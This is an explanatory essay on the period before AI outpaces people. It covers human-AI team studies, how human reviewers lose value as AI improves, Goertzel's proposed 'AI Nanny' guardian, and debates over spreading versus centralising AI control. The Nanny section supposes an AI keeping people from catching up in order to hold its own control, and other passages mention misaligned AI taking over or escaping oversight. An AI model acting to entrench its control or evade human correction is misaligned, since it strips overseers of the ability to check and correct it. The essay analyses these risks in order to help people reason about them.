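*Cyborg Periods*, a post from the ACS research group, describes three stages a task can go through. In the human period, people outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing or make the result worse. A comment below the post suggests identifying the period by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the cyborg period, the money should be split between people and AI. In the AI period, it should all go to AI, because moving even a dollar to human labour makes the result worse.

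Tasks reach these stages at different times, and the order matters. Ideally, according to the post, AI will speed up alignment research before AI research, and negotiation between people before anything that gives them more power. In the post's forecast, people will make the key decisions about AI during cyborg periods, when they are more capable than ever but haven't yet lost control. AI research seems to be in a cyborg period now, since the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people.

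Chess is the usual precedent. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov invented a form of chess in which both players consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs who were good with chess software won a tournament of this kind ahead of grandmasters. The evidence that a person with a computer beats a computer alone was mixed even then, though people still cite that result as proof. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later, stronger program to judge games from 2005 to 2008. Human-computer teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the same moves as that program, but their average error was slightly larger than that of computers alone. In a 2017 tournament, a program finished first and the best team came third.

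In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and may use chess programs. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship three points ahead of the field, long before programs could help. The 33rd final ended in August 2025 after almost three years. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and only ten wins, all of them because one player had died. The other players may have contributed something beyond what their programs did, but the results don't show whether they did.

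Chess had a cyborg period of perhaps fifteen or twenty years, when a person working with a program could beat the program alone. This period may be shorter for other tasks if AI improves faster than chess programs did. But there is a limit to how well chess can be played, because two players who make no mistakes will probably draw. Research has no such obvious limit, so a person's contribution might stay visible for longer.

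### What experiments on such teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of the older evidence, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat both members when the person was stronger than the AI, but adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the result worse. Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference.

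*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments came before today's leading language models and mostly tested simple classifiers, but the newer studies don't overturn the result. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In three of the seven, the clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a program chose between human and AI answers to general questions based on how confident each side was.

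| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Judging bleeding in bowel videos (Campagner and colleagues) | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Finding fractures in spinal X-rays (Campagner and colleagues) | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) | 50% | 69% | 69% |

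In all three medical successes, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, while the AI was more accurate in all four failures.

Campagner and colleagues also prove when a team of one person and an AI can beat both of its members on yes-or-no questions. If the team always accepts answers on which the two agree, it must be right more than half the time when it sides with the person against the AI, and also more than half the time when it sides with the AI against the person. In the bleeding study, clinicians stuck to their own answer against the AI 1,059 times and were right only 410 times.

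The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and warn that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that the clinicians trusted themselves too much. They kept a wrong answer 649 times when the AI was right, and abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 75 times.

People can also trust AI too much. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 416 people on 3,957 items related to supervising AI, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. On 12.7 per cent of the items, the AI was wrong but groups of three people working without help were right. Someone who always knew which side to believe would have scored 78 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the AI alone. But none of the automatic methods for choosing between the answers consistently came close to this. Across 260 set-ups, even the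 best method for each set-up averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the AI or the people did better alone.

Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve the problem. When the AI was wrong, unaided groups were right about 37 per cent of the time, but groups who saw three possible answers from the AI were right only 21 per cent of the time. The groups who saw the AI's answers did better than unaided groups when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An overseer who corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes is less useful, even if their overall accuracy is the same.

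There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who placed orders with help from a language model and a standard planning program scored about 10 per cent better than people with only the program or the model with only the program, whichever did better. Shi and colleagues also found that an AI's mistakes overlapped less with people's than with a second AI's. So a human check can be worth having even if another AI would be more accurate. But these people were online workers checking AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks chosen for being hard for AI.

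### Does the advantage last?

A person working with an AI can make the team's decisions worse if they don't know when to accept the AI's answer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its correct decisions. These invented rates are much better than the experiments suggest. The table shows what happens over 100,000 decisions.

| AI's error rate | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Correct decisions the reviewer spoils |
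|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but goes from very useful to harmful as the AI improves. In practice the reviewer would also get worse at reviewing, because the AI's work would become harder to follow. Teams are therefore useful in the years before AI is far ahead, but would protect people poorly during the gap.

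People could keep two useful roles for longer, though neither protects against an AI that ignores people. One is a veto that only causes a delay. If overruling the AI means stopping for a second look, 999 needless delays may be worth accepting to prevent 90 disasters. The other is telling the AI what they want. According to the comment on *Cyborg Periods* that suggests the $1,000 test, human preferences would still be valuable to a well-aligned AI even once people could no longer help with the work itself.

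### A guardian AI

People who can't supervise superintelligent AI might use a less powerful AI to prevent anyone from building it. AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed this in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and developed it in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. He wanted a good Singularity but thought people needed time to work out how to get one.

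His AI Nanny would be smarter than people, but not by much. It would connect to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large number of robots. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would work to end disease and scarcity, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Within 200 years, a number he admits is arbitrary, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

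Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, and that people are getting worse at monitoring it. He thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely make itself vastly more intelligent. He also opposes permanent limits on technology, so the Nanny has a deadline.

According to the reference entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. If so, people would have to solve most of the alignment problem before a Nanny AI could safely give them more time to work on it.

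The objection is mostly right. Goertzel answers one part of it well, since a program that isn't allowed to redesign itself doesn't need goals that survive repeated redesign. But its makers would still have to choose the right goals, check that the AI really had them, and make sure it would accept correction. Goertzel concedes that nobody can specify the goals exactly, so he would tell the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it had misunderstood them. He admits that it might misunderstand this instruction too. He also expected engineers to write goals into the program explicitly, and thought the task might be harder if they poorly understood how their AI worked. Developers today are in that harder position, since their systems acquire goals through training.

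The Nanny isn't very limited either. Goertzel suggests it might be as far above people as people are above apes. That would probably make it superintelligent, so people couldn't check its decisions. It might also keep them from ever catching up, because people who matched it could threaten its control, and it would have orders to prevent technology that threatened its control. Its deadline doesn't help, because the Nanny would then hand power to another AI whether or not people were ready.

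Even a well-made Nanny would have to stay safe for a very long time. If it has a 20 per cent chance of starting with dangerous goals and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in each later year, people have about a 65 per cent chance of getting through 200 years safely. Without a Nanny, their chance would be 2 per cent under the constant 2 per cent yearly risk in the earlier examples. But if people could halve that risk every ten years on their own, they would have about a 74 per cent chance without one, so the case for building a Nanny depends on the danger otherwise staying high.

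The Nanny also has to be built before anyone develops a more capable AI, because a guardian that is only mildly superhuman couldn't hold one back. Goertzel accepts that setting up a Nanny would take either unusual cooperation between the great powers or one party acting without everyone else's permission. The second route would be hard to distinguish from a small group seizing power.

A weaker version would use narrow AI to search for people building dangerous systems, and human police would make the arrests. This wouldn't require aligning a superhuman mind, but it would still require mass surveillance. Narrow AI could also help enforce a delay, but it would probably be useless against a superintelligence that already existed.

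### Should people spread defences or centralise control?

The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, takes almost the opposite approach to Goertzel's. The "curse" is that governments and companies lose their reason to invest in people once AI does the work, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The series proposes giving as many people as possible their own powerful AI. Because some people would misuse it, the world would first need much better defences.

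To help prevent pandemics, the essays recommend that companies selling made-to-order DNA check both their customers and what they order. Ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill airborne germs, as would a mist of triethylene glycol, which the essays describe as safe to breathe. For computer security, AI could rewrite old, badly maintained programs and help prove mathematically that new ones can't misbehave in specified ways. The essays recommend that governments fund a rapid programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop COVID vaccines.

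Some of these defences would suit the gap well because they don't require anyone to outthink the attacker. A lamp that damages the genetic material of viruses should work against most new ones, whether a person or a superintelligence designed them. A correct proof about a program holds however clever the attacker is, though it doesn't protect against an attacker who bribes an employee or exploits something the proof left out. Scanning messages for fraud is less durable because it pits one AI against another, and the better one will usually win.

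The plan relies on layers of defence, each of which catches some of what the others miss. If four independent layers each stop 80 per cent of attacks, 0.16 per cent of attacks get through. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is then 1.6 per cent over ten attempts and about 80 per cent over a thousand. A clever attacker would also look for weaknesses that several layers share.

The best argument for central control is that if fewer people have dangerous technology, fewer will try to cause harm with it. Bostrom has described an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a single government-led AI project. A careful developer with no rivals would have no reason to rush, and might be less likely to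 build a misaligned AI by accident.

The Intelligence Curse replies that central control would cause the problem it warns of, since whoever controlled the AI would also control nearly all production and no longer need anyone else. Its example is the Soviet Union, where a dictatorship that was meant to be temporary gave Stalin enormous power. Governments also tend to gain powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards. Good defences would therefore protect freedom as well as lives, because it would take a disaster to make people accept something like the freedom tag.

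The two sides also disagree about runaway AI. The essays argue that a misaligned AI would find it harder to take over a world where many others had capable AI. They accept that this fails if AI can improve itself extremely quickly, and that the priority would then be to make sure nobody ever builds such an AI. The twofold acceleration METR found is too small to settle the disagreement.

Neither side has to apply its approach to every technology. The essays themselves include proposals for governments to require DNA companies to check their customers and to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. A government could restrict a few technologies for which one successful attack would be catastrophic, and leave the rest widely available. Deciding whether to restrict general-purpose AI would be harder, since the same model might be used to design both vaccines and weapons.

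Spreading AI widely would also protect people only for a limited time. The essays propose keeping people economically useful for as long as possible, but describe this as a temporary fix. They estimated that AI would need almost seven years to handle month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability. On METR's tasks, the best model reached four hours in early 2026. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach a month in under two years, though AI may take longer to reach that level on real work. Once people are no longer economically useful, the plan relies on them owning AI that earns money for them, so their safety would depend on governments continuing to respect their property.

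### Postponing decisions that nobody can reverse

People could also refuse to make permanent choices during the gap. They might agree not to settle other star systems for fifty years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in outline, or give any new constitution an expiry date. People could do this without understanding superintelligent AI, as long as they could recognise which decisions would be hard to undo.

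Delaying some decisions does much less harm than delaying others. Decisions about how to use other star systems can wait fifty years, because the stars will still be there. But if some AI systems can suffer, postponing a decision about their rights leaves them unprotected in the meantime. In cases like that, people could adopt temporary rules, such as a ban on the treatment most likely to cause suffering, and decide later whether AI systems should vote or own property.

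The case for waiting depends on people judging better later. They might, even without catching up with AI, because they would have seen how it behaved and which of their fears were mistaken. AI advisers could help too. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes a proposed moral adviser that questions its users, as Socrates did, instead of telling them what to do. Users would practise their own reasoning, but a far more intelligent adviser could still steer them through its choice of questions.

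The case for waiting also depends on people still being in charge when they decide. Suppose they have a 60 per cent chance of making a good choice now and a 90 per cent chance in thirty years. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that they will still control the decision by then, and losing control means a bad outcome, waiting gives a 45 per cent chance of a good result. Waiting is better only if people are more than two-thirds likely to keep control. Keeping control may get harder the longer AI stays ahead, so waiting may be riskiest for the people who most need time to think.

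A postponement can fail in less dramatic ways. One country could send out self-copying probes that nobody could call back. Temporary arrangements can also become permanent through habit. South Africa replaced its interim constitution of 1993 within a few years, but West Germany's Basic Law of 1949, also meant to be provisional, is still in force. That turned out well for Germany, but it might not under a provisional AI government that had no need of its citizens.

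An agreement to wait should therefore also settle who will make the decision later, and prevent anyone from gaining too much power before then. The Intelligence Curse proposes banning AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, mainly to keep people at the top of the economy. Such a ban would also keep a later choice open, because a government could still allow AI ownership in thirty years. If it allows ownership now, AI systems may own most of the economy by the time it changes its mind.
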